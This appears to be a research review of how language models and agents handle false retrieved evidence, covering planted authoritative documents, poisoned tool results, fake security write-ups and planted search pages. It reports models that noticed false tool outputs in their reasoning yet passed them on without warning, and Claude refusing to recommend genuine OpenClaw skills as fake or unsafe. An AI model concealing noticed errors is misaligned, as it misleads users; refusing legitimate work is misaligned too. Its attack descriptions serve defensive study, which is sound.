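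Instructing models to count each source only once made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were identical. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence, which moved their estimates further from the correct probability.

The models that did well had some reasoning switched on, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had none, which may explain part of the difference. The puzzles also gave the models information that the web rarely supplies. On the web, even a model that discounts copies perfectly would still have to recognise that twenty differently worded pages come from one person.

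### Adding weight through wording

Later attacks use a single planted document and try to make it more persuasive. AuthChain, the method in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), writes a document that covers every part of the question, attributes the false answer to a respected institution, and includes a recent date. Under the odds rule, the institution's name makes the source seem more reliable. With the recent date, the model can instead treat its own answer as correct in the past but now outdated.

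*One Shot Dominance* tested whether these cues could overcome what a model knew, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without documents. For each question, the researchers changed the answer in a genuine document, then made a second version with the authority cues. They mixed each version with true documents in different proportions.

| Model | Share of documents that were true | Success of the plain false document | Success with authority cues |
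|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o resisted plain falsehoods best, but it lost most of this advantage when the document claimed official backing. Raising the share of true documents from 50% to 75% cut the plain falsehood's success rate against GPT-4o by a factor of seven, but cut the rate for the version that claimed official backing only from 55.5% to 46.1%. The GPT-3.5 figures with a plain document are close to the rate at which a false document overrides what the model knows. For the two newer models, the researchers assumed that they knew whatever GPT-3.5 knew. They also counted any response that contained the false answer as a success for the falsehood, even if the response mentioned that answer only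 to reject it.

Applying the same techniques to true documents can help the model answer correctly. When half the documents were false, rewriting the true ones to cover every part of the question raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1%. In the main tests, a complete AuthChain document succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 74% to 90% of questions, depending on the question set, but after three rounds of relevant conversation it succeeded on only 54% to 61%. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the conversation may have contained support for the true answer.

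*ToxicRAG* goes further in presenting the falsehood as news. Its document presents the true answer as outdated, describes invented events that changed it, and attributes the new answer to several invented authorities. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and question set. The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and the search covered only a sample of each collection, with fewer than 130 genuine passages for one question set. Varying the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference. *ToxicRAG* does not establish which part of the story led the models to adopt the false answer.

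A comparison in the same paper suggests that wording alone can greatly affect an attack's success. An older attack used a fixed template to declare the true answer outdated, and it succeeded on 28% to 58% of questions. When a language model rewrote the template in more natural prose, the attack succeeded on 55% to 77%. The two tests may have used different samples of questions, so the exact gain is uncertain.

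MISBENCH, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues published in 2025, varies wording on a much larger scale. Its more than ten million false texts differ in writing style and in how they conflict with a model's knowledge, and Peng and colleagues found that both differences affected models. Style can be a reasonable clue to reliability when the author is honest, but a poisoner can choose whichever style is most likely to persuade the model.

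The same false paragraph can affect a model differently depending on whose turn contains it. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, placed false paragraphs in turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's and measured how often a model switched from a correct multiple-choice answer to the one the paragraph supported.

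Han and colleagues tested four open models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, all four were most susceptible to text in the assistant's turn. After tuning, all except Qwen2.5-7B were most susceptible to text in a separate user's turn. Tuning rewards a model for doing what users ask, and Han and colleagues argue that it also leads the model to trust what users supply. Their comparison shows that the strongest influence moved from one role to the other, but not that tuning made the models more gullible overall.

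Putting the false paragraph in its own turn, instead of with the question, raised susceptibility by 5 to 8 points for most of the tuned models and by an average of 22 points for one. The difference between the two roles usually shrank when the false text was longer. These layout changes don't make the paragraph more likely to be true, so a reader following the odds rule would ignore them.

### How stored and given answers compete inside the network

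A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion is exponential, so adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by a fixed factor. Parts of the network can therefore combine evidence by adding to the scores, which multiplies the odds as the odds rule requires.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models, false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They traced the models' answers to individual attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads raised the score of the capital the model had learned in training, while others raised the score of the one in the prompt. Adjusting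 the strength of a single head was enough to make a model give the capital from the prompt 88% of the time.

How often the country and the false capital appeared in the training data also strongly affected which answer the model gave. This fits the idea that stored knowledge has its own strength when it competes with the prompt. But nothing in the mechanism guarantees that text from a more reliable source will influence the answer more.

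The experiment tested small models on one kind of fact, and they answered without intermediate reasoning. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer and can compare several documents as they do so. The competition between heads may still affect each word these models write, but the 2023 results do not show how it affects their final conclusion.

### Where models depart from the odds rule

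To apply the rule correctly, a model needs a realistic estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. The models in *ClashEval* were overconfident. Llama-3's unaided answers had an average probability of 73%, but only 23% were correct. For GPT-4o the figures were 68% and 47%. These probabilities are averaged over tokens, which exaggerates the confidence of longer answers, but this is unlikely to account for a gap as large as Llama-3's. A model that overestimates its own accuracy will keep its wrong answers too often, even if it weighs each new document correctly.

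Models that are more confident in a verdict do not always resist contradicting evidence more. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models, without giving them evidence, whether claims were true. They treated a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time, and as unsure if its verdicts varied. They then gave it false evidence on claims it had judged correctly and true evidence on claims it had judged wrongly.

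| Model | Kept a correct verdict: confident | Kept a correct verdict: unsure | Corrected a wrong verdict: confident | Corrected a wrong verdict: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 44% | 41% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 56% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 25% | 58% |
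| Llama3-8B | 30% | 33% | 31% | 40% |

DeepSeek-v3 behaved much as the odds rule predicts. It kept correct verdicts more often when it was confident and corrected wrong ones more often when it was unsure. Qwen3-32B and Llama3-8B, however, kept correct verdicts less often when they were confident than when they were unsure. The reversal for Qwen3-32B is doubtful because it was correct but unsure on only about 3% of claims, and its results varied widely between runs. For Llama3-8B the difference is only three points, but the rule predicts a clear gap in the other direction.

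Qwen3-32B also shows that knowing more answers does not guarantee resistance. Without evidence, it judged 88% of the claims correctly, and DeepSeek-v3 judged 64% correctly. After the false evidence, each still judged about 45% correctly.

False evidence swayed some models more than true evidence did. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 60% of its confident correct verdicts when the evidence was false, but corrected only 25% of its confident errors when the evidence was true. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 70% and 31%. A model that can't tell true evidence from false should respond about equally to both when it is equally confident. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to write false versions that contradicted the original evidence, and they acknowledge that its writing may have had a recognisable style, which may account for some of the difference.

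Models also treated evidence about recent events differently from evidence about older claims. Sun and colleagues collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that came after every model's training cutoff, and kept those that the models had judged wrongly. When true evidence contradicted a confident verdict on these events, Llama3-8B accepted it in 95% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 91%, compared with 31% and 30% for the older claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 were more sceptical about new events than about old ones. Models like Llama3-8B may accept a false report of a recent event much more readily than a false correction of something they learned in training.

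## Which false claims can a model reject once it knows more, and which can it not?

A false report about an event in 2025 may deceive a model whose training data ends in 2024, but not a later model trained on true accounts of it. Other falsehoods may deceive both models because neither can find out that they are false. Park and colleagues tried to separate these cases in their June 2026 study of security agents, which look for flaws in software and work out how an attacker could exploit them. These agents consult write-ups published online, so a false write-up can lead an agent to dismiss a real flaw.

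### False write-ups about 22 targets

The study used 11 practice challenges, each with a deliberate flaw for the solver to find, and 11 real vulnerabilities. Most documentation for the challenges is in Korean, so an agent has little competing evidence in English. Park and colleagues tested two generations of Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated selected cases with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

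In the runs where the agent had to find the false write-up itself, attacks seldom failed at the search step. In failed attacks, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. The write-up had ranked at or near the top of the search results when attacks succeeded.

Agents rejected some false claims about the challenges because the source code contradicted them. Opus 4 adopted others that Opus 4.6 rejected, and both models adopted the rest. Park and colleagues compared the three model families on nine challenges for which the agents had no true write-up. GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted the false claim in all nine, and Claude adopted it in all five for which the study reports a Claude result. The claim led agents to dismiss a real flaw in four challenges and to pursue a different target in three. In the other two, they recognised the right flaw but planned the attack incorrectly.

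The results for real vulnerabilities were just as clear-cut:

| Software with the vulnerability | Timing | False claims that Opus 4.6 adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | Well documented before the training cutoff | 0 of 3 |
| React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | After the cutoff | 7 of 7 |
| Redis | After the cutoff | 0 of 1 |

Each of the 11 false claims was about a safeguard that supposedly blocked the attacker. An earlier generation of the model had adopted the claim about Redis, a widely used database, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific facts about how Redis isolates the scripts it runs.

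### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain these results by the evidence an agent can use to refute a claim. They write S for the material in front of the agent, such as source code and configuration files, and K for the model's parametric knowledge. Their classification, the Verification Boundary, assigns each claim *c* to one of three levels:

- **Code-verifiable (L1)**, if verifiable(c, S). The material at hand is enough to confirm or refute the claim.
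- **Knowledge-verifiable (L2)**, if ¬verifiable(c, S) ∧ assessable(c, K). The material does not settle the claim, but the model knows enough to judge it reliably.
- **Runtime-dependent (L3)**, otherwise. Such a claim typically concerns how outside software behaves when it runs.

In the study, agents almost never adopted code-verifiable claims and almost always adopted runtime-dependent ones. For knowledge-verifiable claims, the outcome depended on the model.

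A better-informed model has a larger K, so it can judge more claims. Some claims that were runtime-dependent for an older model become knowledge-verifiable for a newer one, as happened with Redis. But S does not grow when a model learns more in training. Park and colleagues infer that better models will reject more false claims but will still adopt those they cannot check against either their knowledge or the material.

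The formula supports only part of this inference. It implies that the set of runtime-dependent claims can't grow as K grows, but it doesn't determine how many will remain. The argument that some will always remain depends on facts that a model could neither have learned nor worked out, such as an arbitrary detail of a program released after its training cutoff. The Redis case suggests that there may be fewer such claims than it seems, because Opus 4.6 used older knowledge of the software to reject a claim about a new vulnerability.

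The "otherwise" in the definition also covers claims unrelated to running software. The false report of Tarnbrook Valves' bankruptcy, for instance, is in the same position as a false claim about SharePoint. Under the odds rule, a reader who starts at even odds and reads one page of weight 10 should give its claim a probability of about 91%. Believing such a page is not necessarily a reasoning error, but the agents in the study built a plan on it without seeking further evidence.

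### How much the results can support

Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly from the adoption results. They classed the Redis claim as knowledge-verifiable after seeing Opus 4.6 reject it, so the 7 out of 7 result can't count as a successful prediction. A fair test would require assigning the levels before running any agent.

The well-documented vulnerabilities also raise doubts about whether runtime-dependent claims are a distinct kind. The false claim about Log4j, a Java logging library, concerned how the Java runtime behaves, and the runtime is also external software. Opus 4.6 still rejected the claim, presumably because its training data contained a lot about Log4j. Calling a claim "runtime-dependent" may only mean that a particular model doesn't know enough about the subject.

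Comparing the vulnerabilities by date avoids the circularity, because the date does not depend on what the agent did. Opus 4.6 adopted 7 of the 8 claims about recent vulnerabilities and none of the 3 about older ones. It rejected four claims in all. If date made no difference, the chance that all three older cases would be among those four is

(4/11) × (3/10) × (2/9) ≈ 2.4%

so the contrast is probably not an accident. It may not be due to knowledge alone, however. For the recent vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues deliberately chose claims that the public description of the flaw could not settle.

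The adoption rates are very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, 7 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate as low as 59%, and 0 out of 3 is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%. Park and colleagues also don't state how many times they ran each case, so a rate of 100% for a single vulnerability could come from one run.

When Park and colleagues withheld the true write-ups, agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims. With moderate competing evidence, adoption fell but did not disappear, though they give no rates for this condition. It fell to zero when the code or the model's knowledge strongly contradicted the claim. The near-universal adoption therefore applies to situations like the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, when a false account may be the only one available. It doesn't show how an agent would handle the same claim once the software's maker has published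 an advisory.

### Did knowledge make the difference?

The comparison of Opus 4 with Opus 4.6 does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the newer model may also reason better or be more sceptical of what it reads. Opus 4.6's remarks about Redis are some evidence that knowledge mattered, but the reasons a model gives are not always what determined its answer. Park and colleagues describe no other case of this kind in detail, and they do not report how many challenges the two generations differed on.

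Knowing the right answer often doesn't stop a model from adopting a false one, as the override rates in *ClashEval* showed. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the less knowledgeable LLaMA-3.1 on questions that each could answer without documents. When all the documents were false, GPT-4o gave up 56.8% of its correct answers and LLaMA-3.1 gave up 56.3%. GPT-4o knew more answers, so its questions were probably harder, but even allowing for that, its extra knowledge gave it no clear advantage. The Verification Boundary treats a model as either able or unable to judge a claim, but these models abandoned more than half of the answers they knew.

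Later models could have learned about the vulnerabilities that were new to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four models in the line-up, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All the vulnerabilities in the study were public by then. Fable 5.2 is newer still, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares it with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, the successors of the other two model families in the study.

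If Park and colleagues are right, these models should reject several of the seven false claims that Opus 4.6 adopted, but still adopt similar claims about vulnerabilities that became public after their own cutoffs. Other researchers have since tested related claims, but on different models, so this prediction is unresolved.

### False claims that the model could check

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested false claims that a model could refute from the code it was given. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The model received notes on each function from an analysis program and had to decide whether the function was vulnerable. In some runs, Liu and Gao replaced true notes with false ones. False assurances described a missing safety check as present in a vulnerable function, while false alarms described an existing check as missing from a repaired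 one.

False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities in 5 of the 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. One DeepSeek model, for example, found 75% of the vulnerabilities with true notes and 64% with false assurances. These drops are unexpected under the Verification Boundary. The function itself contradicted the false notes, so they would count as code-verifiable, and models would be expected to adopt almost none of them. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

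The size of the effect varied from sample to sample. On a new set of functions, the DeepSeek model lost only 6 points, which could be due to chance, while a Qwen model that had seemed unaffected lost 11. These losses are much smaller than the near-total adoption of runtime-dependent claims in the study by Park and colleagues. Having the evidence at hand helps a model a great deal, but false claims can still mislead it.

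When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each note separately, it usually recognised the false ones, refuting 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary audits, it disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers and false alarms in 80%. Liu and Gao suggest that a claim that a check is missing prompts the model to search for it, whereas a claim that the check exists gives the model a reason to stop looking. They did not test this mechanism directly, and false assurances are also somewhat harder to refute, because the model must establish that a check is absent rather than find one that exists.

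In the results on real vulnerabilities, all 11 false claims were about safeguards. Agents might have been less likely to adopt false claims that a safeguard was missing.

Park and colleagues say that agents reject code-verifiable claims provided they examine the relevant evidence. Their challenge involving a false claim about SQLite, a common database program, shows how much this condition matters. In the test with search and tools, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. In the comparison of model families, all three adopted the claim. The agents in that comparison either had less of the code or had it and did not use it. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues list the claim as runtime-dependent.

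Data-analysis agents also leave available evidence unused. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that an agent's tools returned but left the source tables intact and accessible to the agent. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model, the share of 118 tasks completed correctly fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

### False claims that nothing at hand can settle

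A better test of the Verification Boundary would keep the claim and the model the same and change only the evidence. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale. Its agents answered questions about a large body of code by querying a database that described it, and could not see the code itself. A false record in the database described a nonexistent function for making user input safe.

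When the researchers asked directly whether the code was protected against a common type of attack, nine models accepted the false record in all 269 valid trials, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats in six of them. The researchers then gave three of the models a second tool, which searched the source code and showed that the function was not there. Two of these models rejected the false record in all of their 10 trials, and the third still accepted it in 2 of 8.

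These results support the central idea of Park and colleagues better than their own study does, because the added evidence must have caused the change. However, there were few trials, and the contrary evidence was unusually clear. In another test, an agent found no trace of the invented function in the developers' records of their work, but it kept its false conclusion, reasoning that such records are often incomplete.

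General knowledge also helped models reject false claims. When false records presented obviously insecure code as an established pattern, three models accepted it in only 0% to 20% of trials. They identified the code as bad practice regardless of what the database contained.

Some other results do not fit the Verification Boundary. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked for an open-ended analysis instead of a yes-or-no answer, acceptance of the false record fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 never accepted the record when it appeared as ordinary text in the user's message, but always did when a tool returned it. Neither change gave the models any new evidence or knowledge, so S and K can't explain these differences.

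A model that can't check a claim can still decline to rely on it. Park and colleagues also found that, on five challenges, telling agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they couldn't reduced adoption of false claims from 100% to about zero.

An agent can also gather the missing evidence itself. None of the agents in the study by Park and colleagues tried to find out the exact version of the software or test how it behaved. The researchers concede that agents able to do so might reject some of the claims classed as runtime-dependent. In their formula, running the software would add its behaviour to S. The level of a claim therefore depends on the agent's tools as well as on what the model knows.

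Such checks are already feasible for many vulnerabilities. *FORGE* (2026) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that sets up the vulnerable software on an isolated virtual machine and tries to carry out the attack. It reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities for $2.77 each. A successful attack would refute a claim that some safeguard makes the attack impossible.

A failed attempt would prove much less. CVE-GENIE could not set up the software in 110 cases, and in 198 it ran out of time or money. An agent that took such a failure as confirmation would become more confident in the false claim. CVE-GENIE also needs the original code, which is public for React, n8n, OpenSSL and Tika but not for SharePoint, Oracle E-Business Suite or WSUS, Microsoft's update service for Windows. An agent would need access to a working installation to test a claim about any of those last three products.

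## How often do agents with search and other tools pass on false results?

An agent can check a claim with its tools only if the tools return true information. Yang and colleagues tested what agents do when the tools return false information. They gave 14 models web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They then changed only the part of each tool's correct results that mattered for the answer.

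The search test used 418 factual questions, with the correct answers fixed as of 21 April 2026. The researchers prepared three false answers to each. For example, if the question was who leads the German government, the false answers might be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "Teslan Fengrave", who doesn't exist; and "11", which belongs to a different question. In the document test, the altered summaries either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim. In the code test, the researchers multiplied or divided the output by a fixed factor and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

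| Tool | Alteration | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Second model | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Second model | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
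| Code | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents adopted less plausible search answers less often, as in *ClashEval*. But when the search returned the answer to an unrelated question, they still adopted it in about one case in eight. The odds rule doesn't justify this, because an ordinary web page shouldn't persuade a reader that the German chancellor is "11".

The 68.0% may overstate how often the page changed a model's answer. Many of the plausible false answers were once correct, and a model with older training data may have already learned them. If it gives one of these answers, that still counts as an adoption, even though the page only matched what the model had learned. The override rate avoids this problem.

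### What the models knew

The adoption rate for plausible search answers was 59.7% for facts that never change, 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones. The override rate hardly changed (53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%), so adoption probably rose because the models knew fewer of the changing answers, not because they gave up known answers more readily.

The altered results also misled models about permanent facts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading those results, several named Albert II, a monkey that had flown into space earlier without reaching orbit.

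The document test shows a similar pattern. When the second model's summary contained a false main claim, agents adopted the claim for 24.0% of papers published before the training cutoff and 55.4% of papers published after it. Here the override rate rose too, from 18.8% to 49.4%. But a model can't have read a paper published after its cutoff, so it must have guessed its correct answers about these papers from the title. The 49.4% therefore measures how often models abandon a correct guess.

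Comparing models gives a less tidy picture of what knowledge does. The figures below are for plausible false search answers.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 41.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.8% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0% | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.4% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 57.2% | 57.7% | 44.1% |
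| Qwen3-235B | 53.8% | 75.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 44.1% | 63.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.3% | 81.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6% | 81.4% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini knew almost the same share of the answers, but GPT-5.4-mini gave up its correct answers three times as often. Across all 14 models, those that knew more tended to give up correct answers less often, with a correlation of about −0.6. Much of that correlation comes from the two Gemini models. Without them it is about −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 12 models.

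The results for the Qwen models suggest that reasoning before answering matters more than a small difference in knowledge. Qwen3-30B with reasoning knew barely more than the version without it, but its override rate was about half as high. However, when the false claim came from the second model's summary, the version with reasoning had a slightly higher override rate (24.0% against 21.5%).

Yang and colleagues also ran four larger commercial models on 90 of the search questions.

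| Model | Correct without search | Received the false answer | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |

These models adopted about half of the false answers they received, and their override rates were well below the average for the other 14. But the override rates are imprecise because each model answered each question once without search and once with it. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The two Claude models received the false answer less often, so they repeated it on only about 36% of the 90 questions.

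In the code test, the models usually found the right answer when they had no tool. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems alone. With the altered tool, the GPT models gave up 49% to 60% of the answers they had got right. Agents adopted far fewer errors when these were easy to spot, as with a reversed sign or a wrong sum, than when checking took more work, as with a logarithm. Across all models, they adopted 56.3% of the smaller errors when the sign was still right and 14.7% when it was reversed. They adopted 13.0% of the false sums in addition problems and 57.1% of the false logarithms.

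False results lowered accuracy more in longer tasks. In one test, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. They got 98% to 99% right when the tools returned true results, and 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

The highest rates came from questions about long documents that the agents could not read themselves, so they relied on a report from a second model. When the report contained a false sentence, agents adopted the false answer in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was 91.9%, but this is weak evidence that agents abandoned something they knew, because some "known" answers could have been lucky guesses. Each question had four options, and without the report the models chose correctly only 40% of the time. An answer counted as "known" if the model got it right at least two times out of three, which random guessing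 would achieve on 16% of the questions.

### Agents that notice the error

Some agents seemed to notice a problem, as they often called a tool more times when its results were false, especially the code tool. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six models in cases where the final answer repeated the falsehood.

The two Qwen models with reasoning provide the best evidence, because their full reasoning is available. In the code test, the smaller model gave the user the false value in 355 cases. In its reasoning, it mentioned a problem with the result in 87.9% of these cases and wrote down the correct value in 73.0%, but it never warned the user. The larger model gave the user the false value in 173 cases. It mentioned a problem in 96.0% of them and wrote down the correct value in 64.2%, but warned the user in only 12 cases.

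In the search test, the same two models mentioned a problem in 50% to 59% of cases and the correct answer in 18% to 29%. A search agent can't check a fact by recomputing it, as it could with a sum, which may be why it named the correct answer less often.

The share of cases with a "problem" is probably too high, because the grading model counted complaints about rounding or formatting, and in a check on search reasoning it flagged some cases that human readers did not. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence that a model noticed something wrong. GPT and Gemini models supply only summaries of their reasoning, and often not even those, so their lower figures don't show that they noticed less often.

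Users would seldom have learned of these doubts, because only 4.2% of the answers that passed on a false result in the search and code tests included a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Of its search answers that passed on a false result, 53% included one. For the other models, the share across both tests was 1.5%.

The researchers also looked for signs of the error in the internal activity of three models. They recorded this activity after the code tool returned a number, using only cases in which the model went on to accept the number. A simple classifier trained on the recordings separated true outputs from false ones almost perfectly, scoring between 0.993 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore contained information that distinguished true outputs from false ones, but their final answers did not reflect it. The classifier may have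 relied partly on conspicuous errors, since some false outputs had the wrong sign or were wrong by a factor of up to 101.

One reason may be that models trust tool results more than users' statements. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false calculations 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but 1.8% of the time when the user stated them. Similarly, GPT-5.1 in *Oracle Poisoning* accepted a false record from a tool but not from the user. In Yang and colleagues' study, the prompt for the code tool also told agents to use it to solve the problem, so some may have been following that instruction. The source made little difference for false search results, which the models adopted 75.4% of the time from the tool and 77.4% from the user. A model can redo a calculation itself but has no comparable way to redo a search from memory.

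### A few planted pages among genuine ones

In the search tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent had no true answer to find. Chen and colleagues ran tests closer to an ordinary search, with mostly genuine results. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each attack, they replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting an invented product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended it, even with caveats.

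Each of 13 models was tested on 308 cases, 44 without planted pages and 264 with them. The attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%.

These averages combine attacks of very different strength. Text hidden in a page, or placed only in the short summary shown with a search result, succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases. One page that appeared to come from an institution succeeded in 14.2%. Three apparently independent pages succeeded in 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%. The pages that cited one another succeeded on 65.7% of requests about consumer technology but only 18.2% of requests about finance.

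The models were better at ignoring hidden instructions than hidden claims. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 2.3% of cases when hidden text contained an instruction to do so, and in 18.2% when text in the same place contained false evidence for the product. This difference supports treating planted false information separately from prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages in their tests of Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. The success rate barely changed when they repeated a single institutional page two or three times, or when they moved the planted pages up or down the list.

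The model was right to give the repeated page no extra weight. But it treated the three seemingly independent pages as separate sources, although they had the same author and nothing on them revealed this. With only 44 requests per condition and one model, the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise from 39% to 77% is too large to be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often resisted the planted pages by pointing out that they looked coordinated and answering from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini, which failed in only 0.8% of cases, averaged 1.4 searches per request, compared with 2.3 for Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini relied mainly on what it already knew.

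The researchers also showed the drawbacks of both approaches by asking the two models to recommend "skills", add-ons that let an AI agent do new tasks, for OpenClaw, a genuine open-source assistant. Without any planted pages, Claude gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. When the researchers planted pages about invented skills, Claude recommended none of them. Its attack success rate was therefore zero, which on its own would look like perfect resistance.

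Claude's refusals depended partly on the stakes of the request. When the researchers changed four requests so that the skill would only read information, for instance by listing flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave no useful answer to three of them. Claude did not reject another agent, Hermes, or a set of ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

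With no planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer to all ten requests. With three planted pages, it recommended the invented skill all ten times and gave the command to install it. Across three kinds of agent, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16. We should expect this if GPT-5.4-mini relies on its own knowledge. It knows established password managers and investment funds that it can recommend instead of an invented one, but it probably knows few skills for a new AI assistant. Chen and colleagues did not vary the model's knowledge directly, so this explanation is a guess.

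### One bad page, or none planted at all

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them older than those in the studies by Yang and Chen, by adding one planted page to five genuine search results. In the simplest design, a program searched once and pasted all the pages into the context. On average, agents then gave answers containing false claims in 72.9% of the misinformation cases and recommended the promoted product in 65.3% of the advertising cases. GPT-5's rates were much lower, at 35.6% and 13.9%.

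These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if the planted page had misled Qwen3-8B, a small model, and that model had answered acceptably without the page. Only 60 of 318 candidate misinformation cases passed. In many cases, a model would also have had little relevant knowledge, because the researchers set the false events after the training cutoff. One question was about the dangers of a supposedly new migraine drug called "Neurozap". The rates therefore don't show how often a page overrides what a model knows.

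The same study shows that retrieving more genuine pages can make a false page less likely to succeed. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose how many searches to run, the planted page succeeded in about 74% of cases, whether the limit was three, six or nine. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use all its searches, the success rate fell to 50% with three, 44% with six and 37% with nine. The planted page appeared only in the first search, so every further search added genuine pages. The success rate would fall less for a real attacker whose page matched several queries.

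They also tested ordinary search, with nothing planted, by asking Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google results. Its answer changed on 46. On inspection, most of the changes made the model more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, often after it had read personal blogs and similar sources.

In some of the 46 cases the model may have corrected its answer, and in others it might have changed its answer without search if the researchers had asked twice, so the 46 can't be counted as errors caused by false pages. Having the model answer each question twice without search would have shown how often its answers change anyway. In a separate sample of 8,933 search results, a grading model classed 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. Shallow articles can be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how many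 pages were false.

### Why the rates differ so much

Three models took part in both of the larger studies, and their results look contradictory.

| Model | Yang: plausible false answer | Yang: invented or extreme answer | Chen: all attacks | Chen: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
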